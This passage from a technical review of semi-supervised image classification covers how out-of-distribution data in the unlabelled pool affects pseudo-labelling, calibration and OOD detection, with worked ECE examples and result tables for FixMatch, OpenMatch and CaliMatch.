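VAT's result fits the boundary experiments that Zhao, Killamsetty and colleagues (2020) first published in *Robust Semi-Supervised Learning with Out of Distribution Data*. Without batch normalisation, distant examples were harmless in those experiments, but examples near the decision boundary did harm. The *USE* image experiments used vision transformers, which normally have no batch normalisation. Tiny ImageNet photographs are more likely than house numbers to fall between two CIFAR-100 classes, where VAT's penalty is largest.

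The journal version of *MixMOOD*, *Dataset Similarity to Assess Semi-supervised Learning Under Distribution Mismatch* (2022), disputes the boundary finding, arguing that it relies on Euclidean distance, which predicted MixMatch's accuracy less well than the paper's histogram measures did. But the paper measured the distance between datasets, and Zhao's claim is about an example's distance from the decision boundary. Noise can be very far from every photograph and still get an uncertain prediction, which puts it close to the boundary. Neither *C-Score* nor *MixMOOD* measured distance from the boundary, so their results are compatible with Zhao's finding but don't test it.

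The source of the contaminants seems to matter less for pseudo-labelling itself. Luo and colleagues added 10,000 images from one source at a time to a CIFAR-10 pool, a design that *Multi-Task Curriculum Framework for Open-Set Semi-Supervised Learning* (2020) also used. With 1,000 labels, accuracy fell from 72.1% to about 67% with scenes or Tiny ImageNet and to about 69% with either of two kinds of noise. With 4,000 labels, it fell by less than two points with every source. *AuxMix* (2022) tested Tiny ImageNet, bird photographs and noise with 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels, and pseudo-labelling did very well against newer methods in most cases. None of these comparisons includes results for Mean Teacher.

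### Contaminants chosen by an adversary

These contaminants were all arbitrary images. An attacker can do much more harm with far fewer images. In *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, Carlini (2021) made MixMatch, UDA and FixMatch give a chosen test image a chosen wrong label in 67% of trials by controlling 0.1% of the unlabelled pool, and in 91% by controlling 0.5%. Ordinary test accuracy did not change in either case. The attack rarely succeeded against pseudo-labelling, Mean Teacher or VAT, which were also much less accurate in his tests.

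## Are semi-supervised models well calibrated when the unlabelled data are clean?

Even with clean unlabelled data, FixMatch and related methods are usually overconfident. The overconfidence is small on easy datasets and severe on harder ones with few labels. There are a few calibration measurements for ordinary pseudo-labelling, but hardly any for Mean Teacher or VAT.

### Expected calibration error

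To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), we sort the test predictions into bins by confidence, usually 10 or 15 of them, and compare accuracy with average confidence in each bin:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

where |Bₘ| is the number of predictions in bin m and N is the total. Suppose the animal classifier makes 60 predictions with a confidence of 0.95, of which 85% are right, and 40 with a confidence of 0.70, of which 65% are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08, or 8%.

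Errors in opposite directions cancel within a bin. Suppose a bin at 0.80 confidence holds equal numbers of cats and dogs, and the model is right on 95% of the cats and 65% of the dogs. The bin adds nothing to the ECE, although the model is badly calibrated for both. Narrower bins hide less error, but each holds fewer predictions, so chance differences between confidence and accuracy add to the ECE. A low ECE also doesn't mean that the model's confidence is higher for correct predictions than for wrong ones. For example, a model that is right 80% of the time and always gives a confidence of 0.80 has an ECE of zero.

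ECE also depends on accuracy. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE is its average confidence minus its accuracy, so it can lower its ECE by getting more answers right without becoming less confident. Such a model's ECE can't be higher than its error rate, so a model whose ECE is higher than its error rate must be underconfident in at least one bin.

Calibration must be tested on examples that the model did not train on. *CW-BASS v2* (2026), a paper on image segmentation, points out that the apparent error rate of pseudo-labels drifts towards zero if we measure it on pixels that the student has memorised. Checking calibration therefore means holding some labelled examples out of training, and labels are scarce in semi-supervised learning.

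### Confidence and other kinds of uncertainty

Confidence and entropy both come from a single prediction. Other estimates compare several predictions for the same image. An ensemble trains several networks and measures how much their predictions differ. Monte Carlo dropout takes less compute because it uses only one network, passing the image through it many times with dropout left on at test time.

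Disagreement helps to separate two sources of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data, as when a photograph is too blurred for anyone to identify the animal. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's limited knowledge, and more training data can reduce it. With an ensemble, a common way to split them is

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy + disagreement

Suppose two networks both give a photograph a 0.5 chance of being a cat and a 0.5 chance of being a dog. The total uncertainty is 0.69, and all of it is average entropy, which suggests that the photograph is blurred. If one network instead gives "cat" 0.95 and the other gives it 0.05, the average prediction is the same, but the average entropy is only 0.20 and the disagreement is 0.49. The networks have learned different things, and more labels might resolve the disagreement. However, this split is only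 as reliable as the ensemble, because networks that learned from the same wrong pseudo-labels may agree and still be wrong.

### Why pseudo-labels encourage overconfidence

Imagine 100 photographs so similar that the network gives them all the same prediction. Eighty-five show cats and 15 show dogs. If p is the probability of "cat", training on the true labels gives an average loss of

−0.85 log p − 0.15 log(1 − p)

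which is lowest at p = 0.85, exactly the right confidence. With pseudo-labels, all 100 photographs count as cats. The loss is then −log p, which is lowest at p = 1, while the network is still right only 85% of the time. Entropy minimisation also pushes p towards 1. True labels can make a network overconfident too, because a large network can memorise a small labelled set, but at least some of them contradict its mistakes.

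Mishra, Murugesan and colleagues (2024), in *Do not trust what you trust*, apply this reasoning to FixMatch and its relatives. When the network predicts the same class for the weakly and strongly altered versions of an image, the unlabelled loss equals minus the logarithm of the highest probability on the strong version, a quantity called the min-entropy. In their experiments, the two predictions soon agreed on more than 80% of the images that passed the threshold. Like Lee's pseudo-labels, the min-entropy pushes uncertain predictions harder than ordinary entropy does. Mishra and colleagues argue that this strong early push makes wrong guesses hard to undo.

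*Are We Overconfident in Models and Results* (2026) makes a similar argument about 3D medical scans and warns that a confidence threshold can't detect the resulting errors.

### How overconfident are these models?

Rahman, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *CalibrateMix*, measured three methods on several datasets. These are their ECE figures, with the test error in brackets, both in per cent and averaged over three runs. The last column is for a network trained with every label:

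| Data and labels per class | FixMatch | FlexMatch | SoftMatch | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4 | 5.4 (7.3) | 4.8 (5.0) | 3.0 (5.1) | 2.2 (4.6) |
| CIFAR-10, 400 | 2.7 (4.3) | 3.0 (4.3) | 2.2 (4.2) | 2.2 (4.6) |
| CIFAR-100, 4 | 35.9 (44.5) | 31.5 (40.2) | 26.4 (37.1) | 6.8 (19.4) |
| CIFAR-100, 100 | 15.7 (22.9) | 18.6 (21.9) | 15.3 (22.1) | 6.8 (19.4) |
| SVHN, 4 | 1.0 (3.7) | 10.2 (7.9) | 1.4 (2.6) | 0.4 (2.2) |

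On CIFAR-10 with 400 labels per class, the three methods are about as well calibrated as the fully labelled network. On CIFAR-100 they are much worse calibrated, and lower accuracy is only part of the reason. With 100 labels per class, FixMatch's error is 3.5 points higher than the fully labelled network's, but its ECE is 9 points higher.

Rahman and colleagues also report that when FixMatch or FlexMatch was more than 90% confident in a CIFAR-100 prediction, the prediction was correct less than 65% of the time. This figure presumably comes from the runs with four labels per class, because with 100 labels per class both methods classified more than 77% of all test images correctly.

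Overconfidence is the usual problem, but FlexMatch must be underconfident about some of the SVHN house numbers, because its ECE on them is higher than its error rate.

Mishra and colleagues found that FixMatch, FlexMatch and FreeMatch were more accurate on CIFAR-100 than a baseline trained only on the labelled data, but less well calibrated. Higher accuracy alone would lower the ECE of an overconfident model, so their confidence must have risen by more than their accuracy.

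*On the Importance of Calibration in Semi-Supervised Learning* (Loh, Dangovski and colleagues, 2022) has the best figures for ordinary pseudo-labelling, in a version with a threshold of 0.95. With 250 CIFAR-10 labels, pseudo-labelling had an accuracy of 53.8% and an ECE of 39.5%, compared with 94.2% and 5.1% for FixMatch. With 2,500 labels, its ECE was 19.7% and FixMatch's was 3.9%. Pseudo-labelling is much worse calibrated because it gives many more wrong answers, not because it is more confident. If both models were overconfident throughout, their average confidence with 250 labels was about 93% for pseudo-labelling and 99% for FixMatch.

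These figures come from a single split of the data, and calibration can vary a lot between runs when labels are few. *Credal Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) reports that FixMatch with 40 CIFAR-10 labels had an average ECE of 8.7% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 5.1 points.

### Limiting the gap between logits

Mishra and colleagues tried to reduce overconfidence by penalising large gaps between the highest logit and the others. For each image, the penalty is

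λ × Σₖ max(0, highest logit − logit k − m)

where m is the largest gap that goes unpunished. If the logits are 12, 3 and 1 and m is 8, the gaps are 9 and 11, so the sum is 1 + 3 = 4. They applied the penalty only to images on which the weak and strong predictions agree. These are the results for a small pretrained vision transformer, in per cent, averaged over three runs. EuroSAT is a collection of satellite images in ten classes:

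| Data and labels | Method | ECE before | ECE after | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 200 | FixMatch | 27.8 | 21.6 | 31.3 | 27.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 200 | FlexMatch | 22.0 | 19.7 | 28.3 | 26.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 200 | FreeMatch | 18.3 | 14.9 | 23.9 | 21.4 |
| EuroSAT, 20 | FixMatch | 8.4 | 4.7 | 11.9 | 7.2 |
| EuroSAT, 20 | FlexMatch | 5.4 | 2.3 | 7.9 | 3.7 |
| EuroSAT, 20 | FreeMatch | 3.5 | 2.8 | 4.7 | 4.3 |

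The penalty lowered the ECE in all 18 of the study's comparisons and the error in 16. Some of these comparisons used STL-10, whose unlabelled images include animals and vehicles from outside its ten classes.

But the models were still far from well calibrated on CIFAR-100, and much of the improvement came from higher accuracy. FixMatch's ECE fell by 6.2 points while its accuracy rose by 3.7, so its average confidence probably fell by only about 2.5 points. The EuroSAT gains are less certain than they look, because FixMatch's ECE had a standard deviation of 5.3 points before the penalty was added.

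Mishra and colleagues say that the penalty does harm if it also covers images on which the weak and strong predictions disagree. With 200 CIFAR-100 labels, FreeMatch's error did rise, from 21.4% to 27.4%, but FixMatch's fell further, from 27.6% to 25.7%, and its ECE fell too. The experiments support limiting the logits more clearly than they support the min-entropy explanation.

Softer targets can also reduce overconfidence, but they can make a model underconfident instead. Label smoothing moves a little of the target's probability from the chosen class to the others. In Rahman and colleagues' tests with four labels per class, it lowered SoftMatch's ECE on CIFAR-100 from 26.4% to 20.9% but raised it on CIFAR-10 from 3.0% to 6.6%. Overconfidence alone cannot raise ECE above the error rate, which was 5.6% on CIFAR-10 with smoothing, so the smoothing had made at least some predictions underconfident.

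### Does better calibration make a model more accurate?

Loh and colleagues argue that better calibration improves accuracy, because a well-calibrated model accepts fewer wrong pseudo-labels and so suffers less from confirmation bias. They first varied FixMatch's threshold on CIFAR-100 and found that the more accurate runs generally had a lower ECE. This correlation doesn't show that better calibration caused the higher accuracy, since the threshold affects both and a more accurate model tends to have a lower ECE anyway. Loh and colleagues acknowledge that none of the settings they varied changes calibration alone.

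They then replaced the network's last layer with a Bayesian one, which learns a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value. For each unlabelled image, they drew up to 50 sets of weights and averaged the predictions. They accepted the pseudo-label if the predictions varied little, regardless of the model's confidence.

| Data and labels | Method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after |
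|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 400 | FixMatch | 56.4 | 59.0 | 36.6 | 33.1 |
| CIFAR-100, 4,000 | FixMatch | 74.2 | 74.8 | 18.3 | 17.1 |
| CIFAR-100, 10,000 | FixMatch | 78.1 | 78.1 | 14.7 | 13.9 |
| CIFAR-100, 4,000 | Pseudo-labelling | 49.1 | 50.8 | 36.0 | 34.2 |
| CIFAR-100, 10,000 | Pseudo-labelling | 66.4 | 66.4 | 23.1 | 22.9 |

With 400 labels, FixMatch's gain in accuracy was about three-quarters as large as its drop in ECE. With 10,000 labels, calibration improved slightly without any gain in accuracy.

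UDA gained the most, with accuracy rising from 44.0% to 59.7% on CIFAR-100 with 400 labels. Loh and colleagues also made the pseudo-labels softer here, but that explains little of the gain, because accuracy was still 57.9% with the original sharpness. The selection rule mattered more, since accuracy was 54.2% when they kept the Bayesian layer and the softer labels but selected by confidence.

The experiments therefore show that a Bayesian layer and a different selection rule can raise accuracy, especially when labels are scarce. They don't show that better calibration is the reason, since both changes also alter which pseudo-labels the model trains on. Calibration can affect test accuracy only through the pseudo-labels used during training, an effect that *CaliMatch* (2025) analyses mathematically. Improving calibration after training can leave accuracy unchanged. For example, temperature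 scaling, a standard fix that divides all the logits of a trained model by one number, can lower the ECE without changing any predicted class.

### Selecting pseudo-labels by uncertainty

*In Defense of Pseudo-Labeling* (Rizve, Duarte and colleagues, 2021) presents UPS, a method meant to select a better-calibrated subset of a poorly calibrated network's predictions. UPS passes each unlabelled image through the network ten times with dropout switched on. It accepts a pseudo-label if the class has a probability of at least 0.7 and the standard deviation of that probability over the ten passes is at most 0.05. If a class has a low and steady probability, UPS gives the image a "negative" label for training the next network, meaning only that the image does not show that class. After each round, UPS labels the whole pool again and trains a new network from scratch, which limits how far errors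 can carry over.

Rizve and colleagues found that selected subsets of pseudo-labels with lower uncertainty had lower ECE. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 labels, their method, UPS, also selected more accurate pseudo-labels than selection by confidence alone. Its final test error was 8.2%, compared with 19.0% for Mean Teacher. *Seq-UPS* (2022) uses the same kind of selection for text recognition.

The ECE finding applies to the selected pseudo-labels, not the finished model. It is partly expected because the images with the steadiest predictions are probably the easy ones, where confidence and accuracy are both close to 100%. A model trained on the cleaner labels from UPS could still be overconfident about difficult images.

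### What weight averaging and VAT might do

Mean Teacher's consistency loss rewards agreement rather than confidence, so it may cause less overconfidence than pseudo-labels do. Averaging the weights might also smooth out brief swings towards extreme confidence. Both points are conjecture, and Tarvainen and Valpola suspected that their teacher was overconfident.

The closest measurements come from other methods. Loh and colleagues used an averaged copy of the network to supply FixMatch's pseudo-labels. On CIFAR-100, this lowered the ECE from 36.6% to 35.0% with 400 labels, but raised it from 18.3% to 18.8% with 4,000. Averaging helped more with PAWS, which has no threshold and labels an image by its similarity to labelled images. With 4,000 labels, PAWS's ECE fell from 23.2% to 19.3%. In segmentation, *FARCLUSS* (2025) found that an averaged teacher's ECE fell from 5.8% to 4.7% during training,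 but did not compare the teacher with its student.

It is uncertain whether VAT makes a model more or less confident, because either change can lower the VAT loss. The version with the entropy term is more likely to be overconfident. Mishra and colleagues report error rates of 35.5% for Mean Teacher and 31.5% for VAT with 200 CIFAR-100 labels, but no ECE for either.

### When unlabelled data improved uncertainty estimates

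Unlabelled data had a better effect in a study of chest X-rays by Calderon-Ramirez, Yang and colleagues (2021), *Improving Uncertainty Estimation With Semi-Supervised Deep Learning for COVID-19 Detection*. They trained a network to recognise COVID-19, either with MixMatch or on the labelled images alone, and tested whether it was more uncertain when it was wrong. They measured uncertainty using softmax confidence, Monte Carlo dropout and a method based on the distance to the average features of each class. ECE doesn't suit the last two because they have no fixed scale from 0 to 1.

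Instead, they made one histogram of the uncertainties for correct predictions, P, and one for incorrect predictions, Q, and measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

where M is the average of P and Q. With logarithms to base 2, the result is 0 if the histograms are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. If 80% of the correct predictions and 20% of the incorrect ones have low uncertainty, and the rest have high uncertainty, the divergence is 0.28.

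With 20 or 30 labels, MixMatch raised the divergence for softmax confidence by 0.2 to 0.32. With 60 or 70 labels the gain was only about 0.04, and with 100 the labelled-only network did much better. The gains for Monte Carlo dropout also shrank as labels were added, and the distance measure worked poorly throughout. Similarly, MixMatch clearly improved accuracy with 20 labels but not with 70 or more.

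The study used only 198 images, 138 for training and 60 for testing, and repeated the experiment with ten random splits. A network that is 90% accurate makes only six mistakes on 60 images, so histograms of these mistakes can differ by chance. This may favour the more accurate network, which has fewer mistakes to count. The COVID-19 images also came from a different source than the others, with patients of different ages and ethnic backgrounds, so the network may have learned to recognise the source.

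The result is compatible with the overconfidence that Mishra and colleagues found. A network whose confidence is 0.99 when it is right and 0.97 when it is wrong separates right predictions from wrong ones well but is badly calibrated. MixMatch should also be less confident than FixMatch, because it averages several predictions and trains on blended images. In Mishra and colleagues' tests, MixMatch was surprisingly well calibrated, though much less accurate than the other methods with the logit penalty.

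A semi-supervised model can also have a low ECE but be uncertain about fewer of its errors. *Rethinking Semi-supervised Segmentation Beyond Accuracy* (Landgraf, Hillemann and Ulrich, 2025) tested UniMatchV2, a descendant of FixMatch that classifies every pixel of an image. On street scenes with an eighth of the labels, its ECE was 2.2%, close to the labelled-only baseline's 1.8%. UniMatchV2 was slightly more accurate, but only 59% of its wrongly classified pixels had an entropy above the median for their image, compared with 84% for the baseline. On Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, these percentages differed by at most three points.

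## What does contamination do to calibration and uncertainty estimates?

Studies of contamination often merge three questions about uncertainty: whether the model's confidence on the known classes still matches its accuracy, whether its uncertainty is high on OOD examples, and whether its uncertainty is higher on OOD examples than on ID ones. ECE measures the gap between confidence and accuracy. AUROC measures the ranking, as the probability that a random OOD example gets a higher uncertainty score than a random ID one, so 50% is chance.

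A model can do perfectly on the first question and fail the other two. Suppose the animal classifier makes 100 predictions on test animals. Half have a confidence of 0.9, and 45 of those are right. The other half have a confidence of 0.7, and 35 of those are right. Accuracy matches confidence in both groups, so the ECE is zero. Now suppose the classifier is also given 100 ships, and its confidence is 0.95 on 80 of them and 0.60 on the other 20. Its average confidence is higher on the ships (0.88) than on the animals (0.80). If we use one minus confidence as the score for detecting ships, only the 20 ships with a confidence of 0.60 score higher than the animals, so the AUROC is 20%. The ECE is unaffected because it is computed only on the test animals.

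The second and third questions can also have different answers. If every animal gets 0.99 and every ship 0.97, the AUROC is 100%, but a threshold of 0.95 lets in every ship.

### How a false label raises confidence

Before a model trains on the unlabelled pool, its low confidence can help flag out-of-distribution examples. In *USE*, Chen and colleagues trained a model on only 200 labelled CIFAR-100 images and plotted the entropy of its predictions. Entropy was mostly low for CIFAR-100 images and high for house numbers, the far-OOD source. For Tiny ImageNet, the near-OOD source, it was spread almost evenly across the range.

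Pseudo-labelling weakens this warning. In the earlier example of a car with the pseudo-label "horse", five updates raised the model's confidence from 0.45 to 0.78. The car's suspicion score fell from 0.55 to 0.22, about the same as for an animal that the model recognises with a confidence of 0.8. A confidence threshold can delay the process, but once an OOD example passes, training pushes the model towards full confidence on it, which makes it more likely to pass again. The model also becomes more confident on other OOD examples with similar features. In *Open-Set Semi-Supervised Object Detection*, Liu, Ma and colleagues attribute the smaller gains they found with contaminated data to a similar process, which they call "semantic expansion".

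Fan, Kukleva and colleagues (*SSB*, 2023) trained a FixMatch-style classifier on CIFAR-10's six animal classes, with 25 labels per class and an unlabelled pool that also contained the four vehicle classes. The classifier used 94.2% of the pool, including 92.1% of the animals, and 58.3% of the images it used were animals. These figures imply that about 97% of the vehicles passed the 0.95 confidence threshold, a higher share than of the animals.

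The classifier was still 91.7% accurate on animals. The falsely labelled vehicles seem to have helped, since accuracy fell to 88.3% when Fan and colleagues used the true labels to remove them. The feedback can therefore make confidence useless as a warning without lowering accuracy.

In *C-Score*, by contrast, FixMatch accepted only 22 CIFAR-100 images for every 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Those figures were doubtful for other reasons, and the studies used different contaminants and numbers of labels. Training length may also matter, because Fan and colleagues probably trained for about ten times as many updates, which would give the feedback more time to build up.

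Contamination can damage a separate OOD detector as well as the classifier's confidence score. Fan and colleagues trained such a detector on the same features as the classifier. Training the classifier on confident pseudo-labels raised its accuracy from 78.1% to 90.3% but lowered the detector's AUROC from 89.7% to 63.5%. They attribute the drop to the classifier mixing the features of ID and OOD images that share a pseudo-label. Giving the classifier and the detector separate extra layers raised the AUROC to 94.8%. These results come from a single split of the data.

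### FixMatch against the labelled-only baseline

Saito, Kim and Saenko (2021), in *OpenMatch*, compared FixMatch with a labelled-only baseline on OOD classes that were present in the pool. OpenMatch, their own method, adds a yes-or-no detector for each known class to FixMatch. They gave the same kind of detector to FixMatch and to the baseline, so these AUROC figures, in per cent, don't come from softmax confidence:

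| Data and labels | Labelled-only | FixMatch |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 6 of 10 classes known, 100 per class | 64.7 | 60.4 |
| CIFAR-100, 55 of 100 classes known, 100 per class | 79.9 | 75.8 |
| CIFAR-100, 80 of 100 classes known, 100 per class | 73.9 | 66.1 |
| ImageNet-30, 20 of 30 classes known, 10% labelled | 80.3 | 88.6 |

FixMatch lowered the AUROC in the three CIFAR comparisons and raised it on ImageNet-30, a 30-class subset of ImageNet. Saito and colleagues suggest that the OOD classes in ImageNet-30 are easier to detect, so the confidence threshold excludes most of them. But the baseline's AUROC was almost as high on CIFAR-100 with 55 known classes, and FixMatch lowered it there, so ease of detection can't fully explain the difference.

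### Kinds in the pool and kinds met only at test time

If false pseudo-labels cause the overconfidence, FixMatch should be worst at spotting the kinds of OOD image that it trained on. Fan and colleagues report separate AUROC figures for OOD classes in the pool and for other image collections that the model met only at test time. They used one minus softmax confidence as the score. The figures are in per cent:

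| Data and labels per class | FixMatch, in pool | FixMatch, test only | FlexMatch, in pool | FlexMatch, test only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 6 known classes, 25 | 37.4 | 87.8 | 51.3 | 87.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 known classes, 50 | 39.4 | 88.1 | 41.0 | 87.9 |
| CIFAR-100, 55 known classes, 25 | 54.5 | 73.2 | 60.8 | 74.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 55 known classes, 50 | 55.8 | 76.3 | 63.7 | 77.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 80 known classes, 25 | 41.4 | 71.4 | 53.7 | 71.8 |

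On CIFAR-10, FixMatch was usually more confident about a vehicle from one of the classes in the unlabelled pool than about an animal. Its accuracy on the animals was still about 91% to 92%, so a developer who checked only accuracy would not have noticed the problem.

Part of the gap exists before the model trains on the pool. The vehicles come from the same collection as the animals, whereas the test-only kinds include house numbers and photographs of scenes. Saito and colleagues' labelled-only baseline, which never trained on vehicles, had an AUROC of 64.7% on them and 80.8% on four similar test-only collections. Its gap was 16 points, compared with about 50 for FixMatch in *SSB*. Difficulty alone is therefore unlikely to explain FixMatch's result, although the two studies used different scores.

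Saito and colleagues' FixMatch results fit the feedback less well. FixMatch scored 4.3 points lower than the baseline on the vehicles and 6.9 points lower on the test-only kinds, so training on the pool also harmed detection of kinds that weren't in it. However, this version of FixMatch had barely learned from the pool. Its error with 100 labels per class was 29.8%, against 30.5% for the baseline, while the error of FixMatch in *SSB* was only 8.7% with half as many labels. Training FixMatch with and without vehicles in the pool and comparing the AUROC on vehicles would test the feedback directly, but neither study did this.

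Methods that train an OOD detector on the pool show the opposite pattern. In *SSB*, OpenMatch with 50 labels per class had an AUROC of 99.4% on the vehicles and 92.4% on the test-only kinds. Choi, Park and colleagues argue in *Let the Void Be Void* (2026) that such methods overfit to the OOD examples in the pool. Their method pushes uncertain images away from all the known classes. On CIFAR-100 with 80 known classes, it raised the AUROC from 88.6% to 91.2% on kinds in the pool and from 76.2% to 79.1% on test-only kinds. The gap between the two stayed almost unchanged.

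Contamination can still improve detection of new kinds of outlier. With 100 labels per class on CIFAR-10, Saito and colleagues' OpenMatch reached 95.0% on the test-only collections, compared with 91.6% for a model trained on every animal label. The effect of vehicles in the unlabelled pool thus depends on the loss, since a detector can learn to reject the vehicles that FixMatch learns to label as animals.

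### Does the feedback affect Mean Teacher and VAT?

Mean Teacher and VAT reward stable predictions rather than confident ones. If the model assigns a 0.45 probability of "horse" to an image of a car, neither method turns that into a target of 1, so repeated training on the image doesn't necessarily make the prediction more confident. Adding an entropy term to VAT does reward confidence.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2020) argue in *Semi-Supervised Learning under Class Distribution Mismatch* that consistency losses can make a network more confident in wrong class assignments, because neural networks already tend to be overconfident. This is plausible, since larger logits can lower the consistency loss on out-of-distribution examples as well as in-distribution ones. But they compare Mean Teacher, VAT and pseudo-labelling by error rate, which doesn't test this claim.

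Their alternative averages all of the network's past predictions equally. Suppose the network gives a ship a 0.40 probability of being a horse for 50 epochs and 0.95 for the next 50. The equal average is 0.675, which still reflects some of the early uncertainty. Temporal ensembling, which discounts its stored average by a factor of 0.6 each epoch, would give 0.95. Mean Teacher averages weights instead of predictions, but with a half-life of an epoch or two it would probably lose the early uncertainty just as quickly.

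The nearest evidence on soft targets is an ablation by Saito and colleagues. They removed the FixMatch loss from their model and penalised differences between its class predictions on two versions of each image, without converting those predictions to hard labels. On CIFAR-10 with vehicles in the pool, the penalty raised the AUROC from about 60.5% to 70.6% with 50 labels per class, and from 75.8% to 88.5% with 400. Training on labelled data alone gave 63.9% and 76.8%. A consistency loss on contaminated data can therefore improve the ranking where FixMatch worsened it. However, the loss resembles the Pi-model's, and the scores came from a separate detector, so the result doesn't show how Mean Teacher's own confidence would behave.

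### CaliMatch's measurements

The most direct evidence on calibration comes from *CaliMatch*, in which Bae, Kim and Do measured ECE with 30% and 60% of the pool from unseen classes. They trained on SVHN with 50 labels per class, on CIFAR-10 with 400, and on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet with 100. The test images came only from the known classes. These are the ECE figures, with the test error in brackets, both in per cent and averaged over five runs:

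| Data | Labelled-only | FixMatch, 30% | FixMatch, 60% | CaliMatch, 30% | CaliMatch, 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 20.3 (14.2) | 2.9 (4.7) | 3.6 (5.8) | 0.3 (3.2) | 0.6 (3.4) |
| CIFAR-10 | 12.1 (23.0) | 9.7 (11.9) | 11.6 (14.5) | 3.1 (9.8) | 2.9 (12.4) |
| CIFAR-100 | 34.0 (39.8) | 23.4 (31.3) | 25.7 (35.3) | 2.5 (27.7) | 2.5 (31.4) |
| Tiny ImageNet | 51.3 (60.3) | 38.5 (53.9) | 40.8 (57.1) | 18.9 (52.5) | 23.3 (55.3) |

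FixMatch's ECE rose by 0.7 to 2.3 points on all four datasets as contamination doubled. Calibration got worse because the model made more mistakes without a matching drop in confidence, not because it became more confident about the known classes. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy fell by four points, while its average confidence fell only from about 92% to 90%, assuming it was overconfident throughout.

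The contaminants may not have caused those mistakes. The pool stayed the same size, so raising contamination from 30% to 60% on the first three datasets also cut the useful images from 14,000 to 8,000. The study also has no clean pool for comparison.

Even at 60% contamination, FixMatch had a lower ECE than the labelled-only baseline. Mishra and colleagues found the reverse with clean data. One likely reason is that their baseline used a pretrained network, whereas Bae and colleagues trained theirs from scratch for 500,000 updates on as few as 300 labelled images, which it could easily memorise. However, overconfidence can't fully explain the ECE of Bae and colleagues' SVHN baseline, because it is higher than the baseline's error rate.

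The choice of method mattered much more than the contamination ratio. MTC, which trains an OOD detector alongside MixMatch, was fairly well calibrated on the known classes of CIFAR-100 at 60% contamination, with an ECE of 8.3%, less than a third of FixMatch's. But its detector was useless for rejecting images from unseen classes, because it accepted practically every test image.

### Adaptive label smoothing

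CaliMatch tries to correct overconfidence during training, before it affects the choice of pseudo-labels. It builds on OpenMatch and works as follows:

1. After each epoch, it sorts labelled validation images into bins by confidence and computes the accuracy in each bin.
2. It finds the bin for each labelled training image and uses that bin's accuracy as the target for the true class. The other classes share the rest equally.
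3. It divides the logits by a number that it learns during training, which helps the network fit these softer targets.
4. It treats the OOD detector in the same way, with separate bins and a separate divisor.

Suppose the network is 97% confident about a labelled image of a cat, but it correctly classifies only 85% of the validation images in the same confidence bin. With three classes, the target becomes 0.85 for cat and 0.075 each for dog and horse. Ordinary label smoothing would soften every target by the same amount.

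An unlabelled image then has to pass two tests. Its corrected confidence must exceed 0.95, and so must its score for belonging to any known class exceed 0.5:

known-class score = Σₖ pₖqₖ

where pₖ is the classifier's probability for class k and qₖ is the detector's probability that the image really belongs to that class. If a ship has classifier probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 and detector probabilities of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.3, the score is 0.25 and CaliMatch rejects it.

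The method needs enough labelled validation images to estimate the accuracy in each bin. Bae and his co-authors set aside 10% of each training dataset. If they took 10% of the full dataset, the SVHN validation set had more than 7,000 images, compared with 300 labelled training images. The corrections also come only from known classes, so they don't directly teach the model how confident to be about images from other classes, such as ships.

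### Better calibration, similar detection

Bae and his co-authors removed each correction in turn. These are the CIFAR-100 results at 60% contamination. F1 combines the share of flagged images that really are OOD with the share of OOD images that the detector flags, and 1 is perfect:

| Corrected parts | Accuracy (%) | Classifier ECE (%) | Detection F1 | Detector ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (OpenMatch) | 65.7 | 25.6 | 0.696 | 33.8 |
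| Detector only | 66.2 | 22.3 | 0.693 | 14.9 |
| Classifier only | 67.0 | 3.3 | 0.709 | 32.0 |
| Both (CaliMatch) | 68.6 | 2.5 | 0.687 | 11.4 |

Calibrating OpenMatch's severely overconfident detector cut its ECE by two-thirds but did not improve detection. Half the test images belong to unseen classes, so flagging every image would give an F1 score of 0.667, and none of the four versions did much better. Scores on Tiny ImageNet were also close to what flagging every image would give. On CIFAR-10, OpenMatch and CaliMatch both detected unseen classes well, with F1 scores of 0.881 and 0.883, but calibration again made almost no difference.

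FixMatch, using one minus confidence as its score for detecting images from unseen classes, reached an F1 of only 0.14 on CIFAR-10 and 0.20 on SVHN. Flagging every image as unseen would give about 0.57 on CIFAR-10. FixMatch evidently assigned high confidence to most images from the unseen classes, which agrees with the results in *SSB*.

Accuracy improved with both corrections, but better calibration doesn't always mean higher accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 60% contamination, ordinary label smoothing of both the classifier and the detector lowered OpenMatch's ECE from 11.5% to 7.4%, but also lowered its accuracy from 86.2% to 83.5%. RankMixup, a calibration method based on blended images, reduced the ECE less, to 9.5%, but raised accuracy to 87.1%. CaliMatch did best on both measures, with an ECE of 2.9% and an accuracy of 87.6%.

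CaliMatch also improved on OpenMatch with larger networks and datasets. With a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, it cut the ECE from 30.7% to 12.3% and raised accuracy from 58.7% to 72.7%. The gains were smaller on ImageNet, with 500 known and 500 unseen classes, where ECE fell from 4.1% to 2.8% and accuracy rose by 1.2 points to 63.0%.

Bae and his co-authors also offer a proof that better calibration reduces the number of wrong pseudo-labels. They bound the probability ε that a selected image is OOD or has the wrong label by

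ε ≤ 1 − min(τ₁, τ₂) + η

where τ₁ and τ₂ are the two thresholds and η is the calibration error. They then show that the training gradient differs from the ideal one by at most an amount proportional to ε. With the thresholds used in most of the experiments, 0.5 and 0.95, the bound is at least 0.5 even if η is zero, so it would allow half the selected images to be wrong. The proof also assumes good calibration on the contaminated pool, whereas CaliMatch calibrates on known classes.

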